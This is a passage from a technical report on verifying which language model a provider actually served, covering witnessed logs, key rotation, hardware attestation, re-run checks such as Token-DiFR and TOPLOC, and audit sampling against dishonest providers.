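The gateway device is still a concept. Its parts exist, and stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record trades, but a software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link runs at 100 gigabits per second. Someone would also have to watch the building for hidden radios and other secret connections. The provider could still answer some requests from a second data centre without a gateway device, a problem the proposal leaves to others. An auditor could detect this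 by taking customers' receipts and asking for the boundary hash that covers each one. These measures would be excessive for a dispute between a hospital and its provider.

### Replacing keys and surviving a theft

A provider that keeps a log for years will have to replace its signing key many times. Flores sets out a procedure for doing this in AIRP. The provider publishes the new key beside the old one and waits until customers' software has the updated register. It then starts signing with the new key and marks the old one as retired, with a retirement time no earlier than the old key's last signature. Checkers reject anything signed with the old key and dated at or after that time.

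A stolen key is harder to handle. AIRP's rule of voiding every signature the key ever made also invalidates honest evidence, but a witnessed log allows a narrower rule. Suppose a thief copies the key on 20 October and the provider notices on 25 October. Receipts in batches that witnesses signed before 20 October, including the hospital's receipt of 7 October, remain valid because the thief could not have added anything to those batches afterwards. Only receipts from those five days, and any that never entered the log, are in doubt.

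A dishonest provider could respond by claiming that the theft happened earlier, on 1 October. It would then have to explain why its own logging system accepted forged receipts for weeks. Short-lived keys also help, because the provider cannot claim that a key was stolen before it came into use. Auditors also need a reliable history of which keys were valid when. Flores suggests an append-only log of key registers for this but leaves it to future work.

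The key that signs checkpoints should be separate from the keys that sign answers, and different staff should control it. Someone who stole only the checkpoint key could sign a false version of the log, but honest witnesses would refuse to cosign it. Some designs ignore these problems; Jamshidi and colleagues, for instance, assume that nobody can extract the signing key.

Hash functions also become less secure over time. Certificate Transparency does not allow a log to change its hash function midway, so the operator has to freeze the log and start another. A provider that does this should record the frozen log's final root as the first entry in the new log while the old hash function is still secure.

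### Showing when a record existed

The provider sets the time in a signed record, so it could be mistaken or deliberately false. To get a trusted timestamp, the provider sends a hash to an outside timestamp authority, which adds the current time and signs both without seeing the record. With one-minute batches, the example provider would need 1,440 timestamps a day, each covering every record in its batch. Witnesses could also provide these timestamps, since IETF's *Updates in witness ecosystem* (2024) lists timestamping among the guarantees they can offer.

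A timestamp shows only that a record existed by a certain time, and the provider could have written it earlier. To show the earliest time it could have been written, each receipt can include the latest witnessed checkpoint, which nobody could have predicted. If the hospital's receipt contains the checkpoint from 14:03:00 and its batch has a timestamp of 14:04:00, the provider made the receipt within that minute.

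### Deleting a conversation and keeping its hash

An append-only log conflicts with a patient's request to delete a conversation. SCITT requires that nobody can modify, delete or reorder the entries, and removing one would break every later consistency proof. The provider should therefore keep the text in an ordinary database and log only a hash of the receipt. The receipt contains digests of the request and the output, each made with its own secret salt. To delete the conversation, the provider erases the text and both salts. The log entry stays and all other proofs still work, but nobody can confirm a guess at what the patient wrote.

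The provider has to decide on salts before the first entry, because it can't add them later. Birkholz and colleagues warn that even with good salts, outsiders can learn from the order of entries and from links to other databases. Before it starts the log, the provider also needs legal advice on whether data-protection law still treats the remaining hash as personal data.

A dishonest provider could also erase an embarrassing answer and blame a privacy request. Providers should therefore log a signed notice of each deletion, giving the entry's position, the date and the type of request. An auditor can then ask to see the original deletion requests behind a sample of notices, and investigate any sudden rise in their number. The hospital can still prove what the answer was if it has kept its own copy of the text and the salts, but if it has to delete that copy too, the evidence is permanently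 lost.

Boundary recording makes deletion harder, because the provider must keep everything it may have to reproduce. One hash can also cover parts of several conversations. In the example with 150 packets, if the provider erased the second answer, it could no longer reproduce the hash that covers the first.

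## Using hardware attestation to tie signatures to the running software

A witnessed log protects the hospital's receipt against later changes, but a provider that controls the signing key can still sign a false receipt. Hardware attestation can remove the key from the provider's control. Software inside a TEE creates the key, loads the model, answers the request and signs the receipt, and the hardware reports which software is running.

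The chain of evidence has six links: measured boot, a report signed by the hardware, a signing key named in that report, an attested GPU (the processor that does most of a model's arithmetic), weights that only approved software can decrypt, and a signature on each answer. If one link is missing, a dishonest operator can often pass every other check.

### Measured boot and the hardware's report

In measured boot, each piece of software hashes the next one before starting it, from the firmware up to the program that serves the model. The hardware keeps the results in registers that software cannot overwrite but only extend, by computing

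new value = H( old value ‖ hash of the next program ).

The final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. Without measured boot, the operator could install a serving program that writes "M-large" in every receipt, and nothing would record the change.

When a customer asks for evidence, the processor signs the register values. Without that signature, the operator could copy the expected values into a report of its own. The signed report also shows whether the processor's security patches are current and whether the TEE is in debug mode, which would let the operator inspect or alter the running program. Tsyrulnikov requires a checker that claims production-level security to reject both debug mode and outdated patches. But the client in *OpenPcc* (2026), a prototype for serving language models privately on commercially available hardware, rejects only debug mode and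 accepts a processor whose patch status is "OutOfDate".

A register value is only a hash, so the checker has to know which program produces it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, proposes that all parties be able to audit the source code and ideally build the program themselves. If their builds match the published one exactly, they know the measured program comes from the source code they read. Without a way to compare builds, the provider could add a hidden function, publish the hash of the altered program and pass every other check.

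The checker must also check the registers that identify the application. *OpenPcc* and several other designs use Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), which turns a whole virtual machine into a TEE. TDX records the measurement of the machine's virtual firmware in one register and those of software loaded later in others. Tsyrulnikov's receipt format makes the registers that identify the application optional, so a checker has to refuse receipts that omit them. The security analysis in *OpenPcc* relies on measurements of the kernel and the application, but the list of checks for the prototype's client includes only one digest of software on the main processor, that of the virtual firmware. A client that made only the listed checks could miss a change to the serving program.

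### A signing key made inside the TEE

A TDX report has a 64-byte field that software inside the TEE can fill with data of its choice. The serving software can use it to tie a signing key to the report, a step called key binding:

1. It creates a key pair in the TEE's protected memory. The private key never leaves.
2. It hashes the public key together with a fresh random value and puts the hash in the field.
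3. The hardware signs the field along with the register values.
4. The checker hashes the same random value and the public key that verifies the receipt, and compares the result with the field.

Suppose the example provider skips this and runs M-large on one honest server and M-medium on hundreds of others. The honest server's report is genuine but isn't tied to a particular key, so the provider can attach it to receipts that the other servers signed.

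Tsyrulnikov allows the bound key to sign only receipts, because otherwise someone might pass off a signature made for another purpose as a receipt. The report that identifies the key must also be the one whose hash appears in the receipt. Tsyrulnikov's demonstration software enforces this only on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which were tested on a type of server without a GPU. On TDX, the receipt refers to a report from start-up, but a separate report identifies the key, so under the draft those receipts count as ordinary signed claims.

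A design can bind a key properly and still leave the customer without evidence to show anyone else. In *OpenPcc*, the client and the server use the bound key to derive a shared secret key, which encrypts the prompt and the answer. The hospital could be confident that the answer came from the attested server, but it couldn't prove this to a court, because it holds the same secret key and could have encrypted a false answer itself.

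### A separate report for the GPU

A TDX report covers the main processor and its software. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that protects their memory, encrypts their traffic with the processor and produces a separate signed report. If the hospital checked only the processor's report, the operator could leave this mode off and read the prompts in the GPU's memory, or alter the weights there after the serving software had hashed them. Every signature would still be valid, so Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting a receipt in the current format as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode.

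A GPU report is not enough by itself either, because it identifies the device and its firmware but not the program that sends work to it. The processor and GPU reports also have to come from the same machine, or the operator could combine reports from different servers. The software in the TEE should therefore request the report from the GPU it is about to use. In *OpenPcc* the server collects both reports and sends them to a verification service run by Intel, which returns a single signed token. The client then confirms that the GPU is the expected model, that secure boot is on and debugging is off, and that the GPU's measurements match. Using the service is convenient, but the customer has to trust it as well as the chips.

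Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a fallback for accelerators without a confidential mode, in which only the TEE may communicate with the accelerator. They warn that this is not fully secure, because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Their paper does not cover the connections between accelerators, which matter for large models. A model spread over several servers also needs attestation reports from every server.

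### Weights for approved software only

In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the weights sit in storage in encrypted form and a key management service holds the key. The service releases it as follows:

1. The serving program in the TEE sends the service an attestation report that contains a temporary public key.
2. The service verifies the report and checks that it describes an approved program.
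3. The service encrypts the weight key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
4. The program decrypts the weight key, and with it the weights, inside the TEE.

Without this link, the company that hosts the machines could copy the weights from disk or load them into its own program. The link is only as strong as the service's access policy. If the service runs in the host's cloud, an attacker who takes over the model owner's account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights anywhere. Running the service on the model owner's own machines avoids that, but the owner has to build it securely and expose it to an outside network. The policy also has to stop approving old programs, because an attacker can run an approved version with a known flaw to obtain the weights.

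Protecting the weights does not show which model a server is running. The serving program in this design is a generic loader that can run many different models, so two servers could produce matching measurements while one ran M-large and the other M-medium. Logging each key release, as the paper recommends, would show which server could decrypt M-large, but not that it used M-large for the hospital's question. A provider that owns the model and runs the servers can also encrypt a cheaper model's weights and approve the release of their key. To identify the model, the attested software has to hash the weights and sign the digest, or the measurement has to cover the weights, as in Tinfoil's disk-read checks.

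### Signing each answer

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, connect the weights to individual answers. Their system lets people who do not trust each other put questions to a language model about private data that none of them may see. It produces three linked attestations, in which Sign uses a key protected by the TEE and n is a random value from the checker:

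a = Sign( H(weights), n )

b = Sign( H(input), n )

c = Sign( H(system prompt ‖ a ‖ b ‖ output), n ).

The third attestation contains the first two, so nobody can replace the model or the input without invalidating the third. The weight digest covers the base model and its adapter. A second model checks the output for leaks and rewrites any answer that fails. Further attestations cover both steps, so a verifier can tell which text came from a filter. The signatures do not list sampling settings, so a customer would have to find those in the measured software or in a manifest.

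The system hashes the weights once at start-up, using a single hash over all of them. This took 58 to 65 seconds for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB, hashing the 554 GB of Kimi K2 at the same rate would take more than half an hour, so a large provider would want to hash chunks in parallel.

The hardware's evidence identifies the software that started at launch, and the signature on each answer shows that the key created by this software was used. If an attacker later takes over the running program through a bug, the registers keep their values and the program goes on producing valid receipts. The software could also sign a receipt long before or after the time written in it. A random value supplied by the customer assures only that customer that the receipt wasn't made in advance, so Tsyrulnikov points later auditors to an outside log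 for reliable times.

Requesting a new hardware report for every answer would show that the machine was still in its attested state, but it would not expose tampering in memory either, because the registers would hold the same values. It would also be slow. In *OpenPcc* a complete attestation took about 2.03 seconds, including calls to the verification services. The example provider would have about 235 of these in progress at any moment. Reusing each report for n requests reduces the cost per request to

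2,032 / n + 1.53 milliseconds,

where 1.53 milliseconds is the time for the client's checks. That comes to about 22 milliseconds for 100 requests and 3.6 for 1,000. The prototype reuses a report for about five minutes, which is the lifetime of Intel's token.

Duddu and He avoid repeated hardware reports by having the hardware attest a signing key once and then using that key to sign each answer. In one of their tests, hashing and signing took 0.42 to 0.62 milliseconds per participant, which is short enough for any provider. They report overheads of a few thousandths of a percent, but those percentages are so low because the total time includes the 8.6 seconds the second model takes to check each answer.

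### Which designs identify the model

Most deployed and proposed systems of this kind protect the customer's data but leave the customer to assume that the right model is running. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the service behind Apple Intelligence, is the largest example in *OpenPcc*'s survey. Apple publishes its server software images in a transparency log, so outsiders can inspect what its machines should be running, though they can't rebuild the images completely from source. Requests pass through another company's relay, which keeps a compromised server from linking a question to a user's internet address.

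The survey's main objection is that Apple makes the chips, certifies them and runs the service, so a customer who suspects Apple would have to rely on Apple's hardware for the evidence. The survey's ratings call for some caution, because it gives its own design full marks on all seven criteria. It also gives Google full marks for separating the operator from the party that vouches for the hardware, even though the text says Google is both. None of the criteria concerns which model wrote an answer.

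| Design | Stage | What the customer can check | Evidence of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Design paper | The loader program, and that only the TEE can decrypt the data | None, because the loader is generic |
| *OpenPcc* | Prototype on one H100 | The processor, the GPU and the encryption key | None among the client's checks |
| Private Cloud Compute | In use by Apple's customers | The server software, against a public log | Not among the survey's criteria |
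| Tsyrulnikov | Draft and demonstration software | The signing key and the software that created it | A digest, if the attested software computes it while loading the weights |
| Duddu and He | Prototype on one H100 | The weights, input, system prompt and output | A signed digest, linked to each answer |

The design by Duddu and He is the best starting point for disputes over model substitution, but they tested it only with small models on a single GPU. A commercial version would need to sign a hash of the full manifest. The other designs could add a weight digest with few other changes, although *OpenPcc* would also need a signing key so that its customers could show the evidence to others.

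### What the TEE costs

The performance overhead of confidential computing depends more on the serving software than on the encryption. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared a server with eight Nvidia Blackwell B200 GPUs with confidential computing on and off.

| Work on B200 GPUs | Overhead |
|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
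| Four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| One GPU, serving engine as shipped | About 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Much of the avoidable slowdown comes from the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer when encrypted, and generating one token for a batch of users can require about 180 commands. In a synthetic test, sending them one at a time made each step take 2.41 times as long as it did without protection. Recording the whole sequence once and sending it as a single command reduced that to 1.04 times.

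When several GPUs run one model, they also have to encrypt the data they exchange, and tuning cannot remove that overhead. Using no more GPUs than the model needs can help. In the test with four GPUs, the model ran at 94% of its eight-GPU speed and had half the overhead.

With a 3% loss of speed, the example provider would have to buy about 103 servers instead of 100. With a 30 to 40% loss, it would need 143 to 167. The low figures come from Confidential.ai, a vendor of this technology, and cover one physical server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation, start-up time or traffic between servers, or test whether the protection was secure.

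Results on older GPUs vary more. On an H100 running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, *OpenPcc*'s median delay before the first token was 6.7% longer than that of the same service without protection, and later tokens came about 3.8% more slowly. For a single short prompt, the initial delay rose by 28.9%. *EnclaveX* (2026), which tested the newer H200, also found that the overhead shrinks with larger batches and longer inputs. Duddu and He cite three benchmarks from 2024 to 2026 with overheads below 7%. One of them, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), warns providers to measure each model separately rather than assume a fixed overhead.

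The hardware has other limits. Data passes between the processor and each GPU through an encrypted staging area at about 10 GB per second on the B200 server. Intel and AMD have developed ways for a device to exchange data with a TEE more directly, but *EnclaveX* reports that Nvidia does not yet support them for its confidential GPUs. Confidential mode also disables detailed GPU profiling to keep secrets from leaking through the profiler, so engineers would have fewer tools for tracing a fault like Anthropic's compiler bug of August 2025.

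### Physical attacks and old receipts

Since 2025, researchers have published attacks that undermined attestation on some Intel and AMD platforms. The attacks require physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to withstand attacks of this kind.

That answer may satisfy a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and trusts the provider's physical security. It is less helpful for detecting model substitution, because the AI company under suspicion may run M-large on its own servers, where it has full physical access. Attestation is therefore more convincing when an independent company houses the machines and controls physical access to them. A forged processor report also weakens the GPU's report, since the checker no longer knows which software requested it.

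The designs offer little protection against side-channel and physical attacks. *OpenPcc* treats side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing, as out of scope, and so do Duddu and He. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical access among the risks, and cite a RAND report that calls for trusted execution environments (TEEs) with physical protections when a model is dangerous enough to attract the most capable thieves.

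Receipts from a compromised platform still verify. Tsyrulnikov accepts that a hardware flaw voids all evidence of what ran in the TEE, but the draft defines no way to revoke the affected receipts. Checkers have to follow the manufacturers' security notices and keep their own list of acceptable processors and patch levels.

A witnessed log can preserve trust in receipts that it recorded, along with their attestation reports, before the attack became practical, just as it can for receipts recorded before a signing key was stolen. The attack's publication date is not a safe cutoff, because others may have known the method earlier. The log would not help with the hospital's receipt of 7 October 2026 if that receipt came from an affected platform, because the provider could have forged the report that same day.

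Providers should archive the full attestation report, the processor model, the patch level and the name of whoever housed the machine. A receipt may contain only a hash of the report, and an auditor needs the original to tell which receipts a newly published attack affects. The provider should also sign the TEE's public key with its ordinary company key, so that if the hardware evidence later proves unreliable, the hospital still has a claim that the provider cannot easily disown.

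## Re-running a sample of requests to check the claimed model

Attestation is only as reliable as the hardware and the people with physical access to it, a dependence that a re-run check avoids. An auditor re-runs a logged request on a trusted copy of the model and compares the result with the logged output. For the hospital's question, the auditor needs the full prompt, the answer, the manifest, the random seed and M-large's weights. A provider that refuses to share its weights would have to offer something else, such as a cryptographic proof of the computation.

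Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it. A model generates an answer one token at a time, with a separate pass through the network for each token. The auditor already has the full answer, so it can feed in the prompt and answer together and get the model's prediction at every position from a single pass. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain at three to five times in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained on machines run by many independent operators, reports checks up to 100 times faster than the original generation.

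### Why an honest re-run can differ

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.1) − 100 gives 0, because 100.1 rounds to 100, but (100 − 100) + 0.1 gives 0.1. A GPU adds up a long list of numbers to compute each value in the network, and several things can change the order of the additions.

One source of variation is batching, in which a server processes several customers' requests together. The size of the batch affects the order of the additions, and it depends on how busy the server was at 14:03:11, which an auditor cannot recreate. The type of GPU, the software version and the number of GPUs that share the model also have an effect. Mixture-of-experts models add another source of variation. Each token passes through only a few parts of such a model, called experts, and an expert may be able to process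 only a limited number of tokens at once. The choice of experts for the hospital's tokens can therefore depend on what other customers sent at that moment.

The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model chooses when two are nearly tied, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that sent one prompt to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different outputs.

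Deterministic kernels remove part of this variation. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, and a batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. If the model, the engine and the GPU type also stay the same, a re-run gives identical numbers, and the auditor only has to test for equality. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the serving engines vLLM and SGLang have recently adopted this approach. *LLM-42* proposes an alternative in which the engine generates tokens as usual, checks them with the same model before releasing them, and rolls back when it detects a mismatch.

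Batch-invariant kernels don't help if the auditor has a different type of GPU from the provider or the provider has written its own engine. A check that works across such setups has to allow small differences in output but still detect the substitution of a cheaper model.

### Scoring one token by hand

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, measures how far each of the provider's tokens is from the one the auditor's copy of the model would have chosen with the same random numbers.

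At each position, the model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score ℓᵢ, called a logit. Most modern engines then choose a token by the Gumbel-Max method. From a seed, the software draws a random number gᵢ for each token, following a fixed curve called the Gumbel distribution. It computes

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ,

where T is the temperature, and picks the token with the largest z. Over many seeds, each token comes up with the probability that the model assigned to it. But one seed always gives the same draws, so the auditor can reproduce the randomness exactly, and only the numerical noise in the logits remains.

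If t\* is the provider's token and t̂ is the one with the largest z on the auditor's copy, the score is

s = min( z(t̂) − z(t\*), Δ ),

where Δ is a cap that keeps a few extreme values from dominating the average. A token that the sampling settings should have excluded gets the full cap.

Suppose the hospital's answer has reached "Take the tablet", the temperature is 1, and three tokens are in contention:

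| Token | Logit ℓ | Random draw g | z | Score if the provider sent this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "once" | 3.10 | 0.20 | 3.30 | 0.05 |
| "twice" | 3.00 | 0.35 | 3.35 | 0 |
| "daily" | 1.20 | 1.10 | 2.30 | 1.05 |

The auditor's copy picks "twice". If the provider sent "once", the gap is only 0.05, and rounding could explain it. If the provider sent "daily", rounding is a much harder explanation to accept. In the tests on Llama 3.1 8B, honest setups scored above 0.15 on no more than about one token in 1,000, while a version with 4-bit weights scored above 1.04 on about one in 100. One score of 1.05 still proves little, so the auditor averages the scores over many tokens.

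To decide how high an average is too high, the auditor calibrates the test:

1. It generates answers on trusted machines with the configuration in the manifest, using every GPU type and engine that it is willing to accept.
2. It scores each token and sets the cap, for instance at the level that 99.9% of honest scores stay below.
3. It averages the scores over batches as large as the one it plans to audit.
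4. It sets a threshold τ that only 1% of honest batches exceed.
5. It scores the provider's batch and flags it if the average is above τ.

Karvonen and colleagues collected roughly a million tokens for each of nine configurations per model. They found that a well-chosen cap could reduce the number of tokens needed more than fivefold.

### What Token-DiFR detects and misses

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens match exactly between an honest provider and the auditor, although their detailed results range from 95% to nearly 100%, depending on the setup. A high match rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict. Models with 4-bit weights still matched on 92 to 93% of tokens, and runs with the wrong seed matched on 76 to 85%. Counting only matches therefore discards the information in the size of the gaps.

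The study measures detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random bad batch scores higher than a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. That figure includes thresholds that would raise many false alarms. With false alarms limited to 1%, the AUC was 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1.000 at 1,000 tokens, the length of two of the example provider's answers.

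Smaller changes take more text to detect. A provider can save memory by storing the KV cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for the conversation, at 8-bit precision. Detecting this reliably on the same model took 10,000 tokens, or 20 answers. Even with 10,000 tokens, the check did not detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, or a simulated bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time.

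These failures came from calibrating across several GPU types, which made scores from honest providers vary more. When the provider and the auditor used the same hardware and engine, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every change tested. Counting only the largest scores also exposed the bug at 10,000 tokens. The manifest for M-large lists the engine but not the GPU type, and adding the GPU type would make re-run checks more sensitive.

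The two sides also have to agree on which differences are acceptable. One honest setup that used Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM differed from the reference about as much as an 8-bit cache did, so Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face setup out of their main results for the mixture-of-experts model.

The same difficulty arose when they tested five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They sent each one 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, so no seed is needed. Groq's scores were close to those of the full 16-bit model, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of the gap. A dishonest service could also pass this test by running the right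 model only for requests at temperature zero.

If a provider won't share seeds, an auditor can instead measure cross-entropy, the average surprise of the answer's tokens under the claimed model. For changes such as quantization, this takes about five to ten times as much text as a check that uses seeds, and it is easy to defeat. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit model to about 0.89 so that its cross-entropy matched the average expected from the claimed model. Detection by cross-entropy then fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the change.

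### Why the provider must not choose the seed afterwards

Suppose the hospital asks a yes-or-no question, M-medium outputs "yes", and M-large would output "yes" only 10% of the time. If the provider is allowed to disclose the seed after the auditor has selected this request, it can run M-large once and try seeds until one produces "yes", which takes ten tries on average. The re-run then matches perfectly, even though the provider has run M-large only on the few requests the auditor selected.

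A long answer is harder to fake if a single seed covers all of it. In the tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the average surprise was about 0.5 per token in natural-log units, so a random seed would reproduce a given 500-token answer with a probability of about e⁻²⁵⁰, or 1 in 10¹⁰⁸. But the provider only needs an average score below τ, and if it can claim a separate seed for each token, it can fake the answer one token at a time.

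Fixing the seed before the answer is not enough if the provider chooses the seed. The provider could generate 100 answers with M-large from 100 seeds, send the one that recommends a partner's drug, and still pass every re-run check.

The customer should therefore supply the seed, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend an API parameter for this. The hospital's receipt already contains a random identifier that the hospital chose, so the provider could also compute

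seed = H( exchange identifier ‖ request digest ).

Both values are in the signed receipt, and any auditor can repeat the calculation.

The provider and the auditor also have to use the seed in exactly the same way. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of Ollama, a program for running models locally, which skips the random draw when the sampling settings leave only one possible token. If the auditor's software makes the draw anyway, its random number generator would be one step ahead of the provider's from then on. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them, requires further records. For one common version, the provider would have to log whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or an extra token. Karvonen and colleagues describe how to check such a log but have not tested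 the method.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

Comparing tokens is a coarse check, since even a 4-bit version usually produces the same token as the claimed model. The network's internal values, called activations, can differ even where the tokens match. While answering, the provider saves a compressed record of these values, called an activation fingerprint. The auditor later compares it with a fingerprint from its own copy of the model.

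*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes the fingerprint from the network's last layer, which holds 4,096 values per token in Llama 3.1 8B. Once every 32 tokens, the provider picks out the 128 largest values and their positions, because large values survive rounding better than small ones. In a test with 2,000 prompts, the part of each number that sets its rough size agreed for 99.5% of the top 128 values, against 91.5% of all 4,096. Storing each value with its position would take 6 bytes, so the provider instead stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, at 2 bytes each. Decoding requires one more 2-byte number, which brings the fingerprint to 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 for the full values.

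The auditor computes its own top 128 values and compares them with the polynomial. It rejects the answer if more than 38 differ in rough size, or if the finer digits of the rest differ too much. Honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatches in rough size. A hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67, and a different model caused at least 125.

Ong and colleagues report no errors in these tests. They concede, however, that 8-bit and 16-bit inference give similar fingerprints, and that a slightly retrained model or a minor prompt change would be harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues consider a single fixed threshold unsuccessful at detecting small deviations such as quantization.

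Their own scheme, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations a by a random matrix P that both sides generate from a shared seed. This reduces thousands of values to a handful, f = Pa, while roughly preserving the distances between different sets of activations. The auditor computes f̂ from its own copy and measures the distance between f and f̂. With this method, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. The results below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, as AUC with false alarms limited to 1%:

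| Change | Token-DiFR, 1,000 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.718 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.506 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.507 |

According to Karvonen and colleagues, fingerprints usually take 5 to 20 bytes per token. At that rate, the example provider would store 25 to 100 gigabytes of fingerprints a day, more than the 20 gigabytes that the answers take up. On matched hardware, Activation-DiFR detected an 8-bit cache almost perfectly with 0.375 bytes per token, or about 1.9 gigabytes a day. With different GPUs on each side, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32.

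All such fingerprints cover the network's computation but not the choice of tokens, and the last two rows of the table reflect this limit. A provider could let M-medium write the answer, then pass the finished text through M-large once and save a genuine M-large fingerprint from that pass.

This provider could save money, although Karvonen and colleagues reply that it gains nothing because it still has to run the correct model. By their own figures, reading a finished text is three to five times as efficient as writing one, so if M-medium costs a fifth as much to run as M-large, the provider would save roughly half. Token-DiFR would detect the substitution because M-medium's words would not fit the seed, so an auditor who needs strong evidence should use both methods.

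The provider should also put a hash of each fingerprint in the receipt. Otherwise it could run M-large only after the auditor selects an answer. If the weights are secret, the provider will want to know how much the fingerprints reveal about them.

### How many answers to check

An auditor can't re-run 10 million answers a day, but it can check a random sample. Let α be the share of bad answers and d the probability that a check detects a bad answer. A single check exposes the fraud with probability αd, so, as with records omitted from a log, all N checks miss it with probability (1 − αd)ᴺ. If the auditor accepts a chance η of missing the fraud, it needs

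(1 − αd)ᴺ ≤ η, which gives N ≥ ln(η) / ln(1 − αd).

For η = 5%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Bad answers (α) | Detection rate per check (d) | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 29 |
| 10% | 1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |

The second row is an example from *IMMACULATE*, which rounds the result to 3,000. The number of checks needed does not depend on the provider's total traffic, so 299 checks work as well for 10 million answers as for 100,000. Those checks would cover about 150,000 output tokens and cost less than a dollar, based on the price of a few dollars per million tokens that Karvonen and colleagues give for generating text.

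The formula assumes that honest answers never fail a check. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate, 299 checks on an honest provider will produce about three alarms, and the chance of at least one is 95%. The auditor then has to compare failure rates. With perfect detection and 1% bad answers, a dishonest provider would fail about 2% of checks instead of 1%. Telling those rates apart with a 5% chance of each kind of error takes roughly 1,600 checks. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), a design for an open network of machines that serve models, treats the ratio of the false-alarm rate to d as deciding whether such a network can work.

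The provider must also be unable to predict which answers the auditor will check. In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, an answer is due for an audit if

H( label ‖ H(receipt) ‖ ρ ) / 2²⁵⁶ < p,

where p is the published audit rate and ρ is a public random value released only after the deadline for logging receipts. The left side behaves like a random number between 0 and 1, so a share p of the answers qualifies, and anyone can confirm the selection. With p = 0.003%, the example provider would face about 300 audits a day. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which applies the idea to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), likewise draws its sample only after the provider has sealed its records.

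When the auditor samples from the log, it reads real customers' prompts, and the provider has to store them until the sample has been chosen. *IMMACULATE* avoids both problems by having the auditor pose as a customer and send its own requests. This works only if the provider can't recognise those requests. *IMMACULATE* also assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of queries, since cheating on very few would save it little money.

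### One targeted substitution

That assumption fails when the provider has a motive other than saving money. Suppose the provider serves M-large to everyone but gives the hospital one answer from M-medium. The sample of 299 would have a 0.003% chance of including that answer. To have a 95% chance of including it, the auditor would have to check 9.5 million of the day's 10 million answers. Even if all 299 checks pass, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of answers were bad, which could still mean almost 100,000 bad answers a day.

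The hospital should instead ask the auditor to re-run its own request. From a 500-token answer, Token-DiFR can detect an entirely different model and probably 4-bit weights, but not an 8-bit cache. A one-word answer gives it almost no evidence, so a fingerprint saved when the answer was generated would be much better evidence. In either case, the provider must still have the weights and the logged request when the hospital complains.

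### Testing an API from outside

An auditor without access to logs can only send requests and study the replies. Most such tests also need the claimed model's weights, or at least a trusted set of its outputs.

Cai and colleagues tested several methods against a provider that tries to avoid detection. The classifiers that could not recognise quantized models do much better when the models differ more. In earlier research with the same setup, classifiers distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and large from small models in the same series with about 80%. Benchmarks were little help in detecting quantization. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher than the original.

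They also tried model equality testing, which sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy and compares how often the replies have the same token in the same position. They used 25 prompts and replies of up to 50 tokens. The test usually missed a complete switch to 8-bit weights for the smaller models. It worked better for larger ones, but if the provider used the 8-bit version for only 20% of replies, the test flagged it about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest provider.

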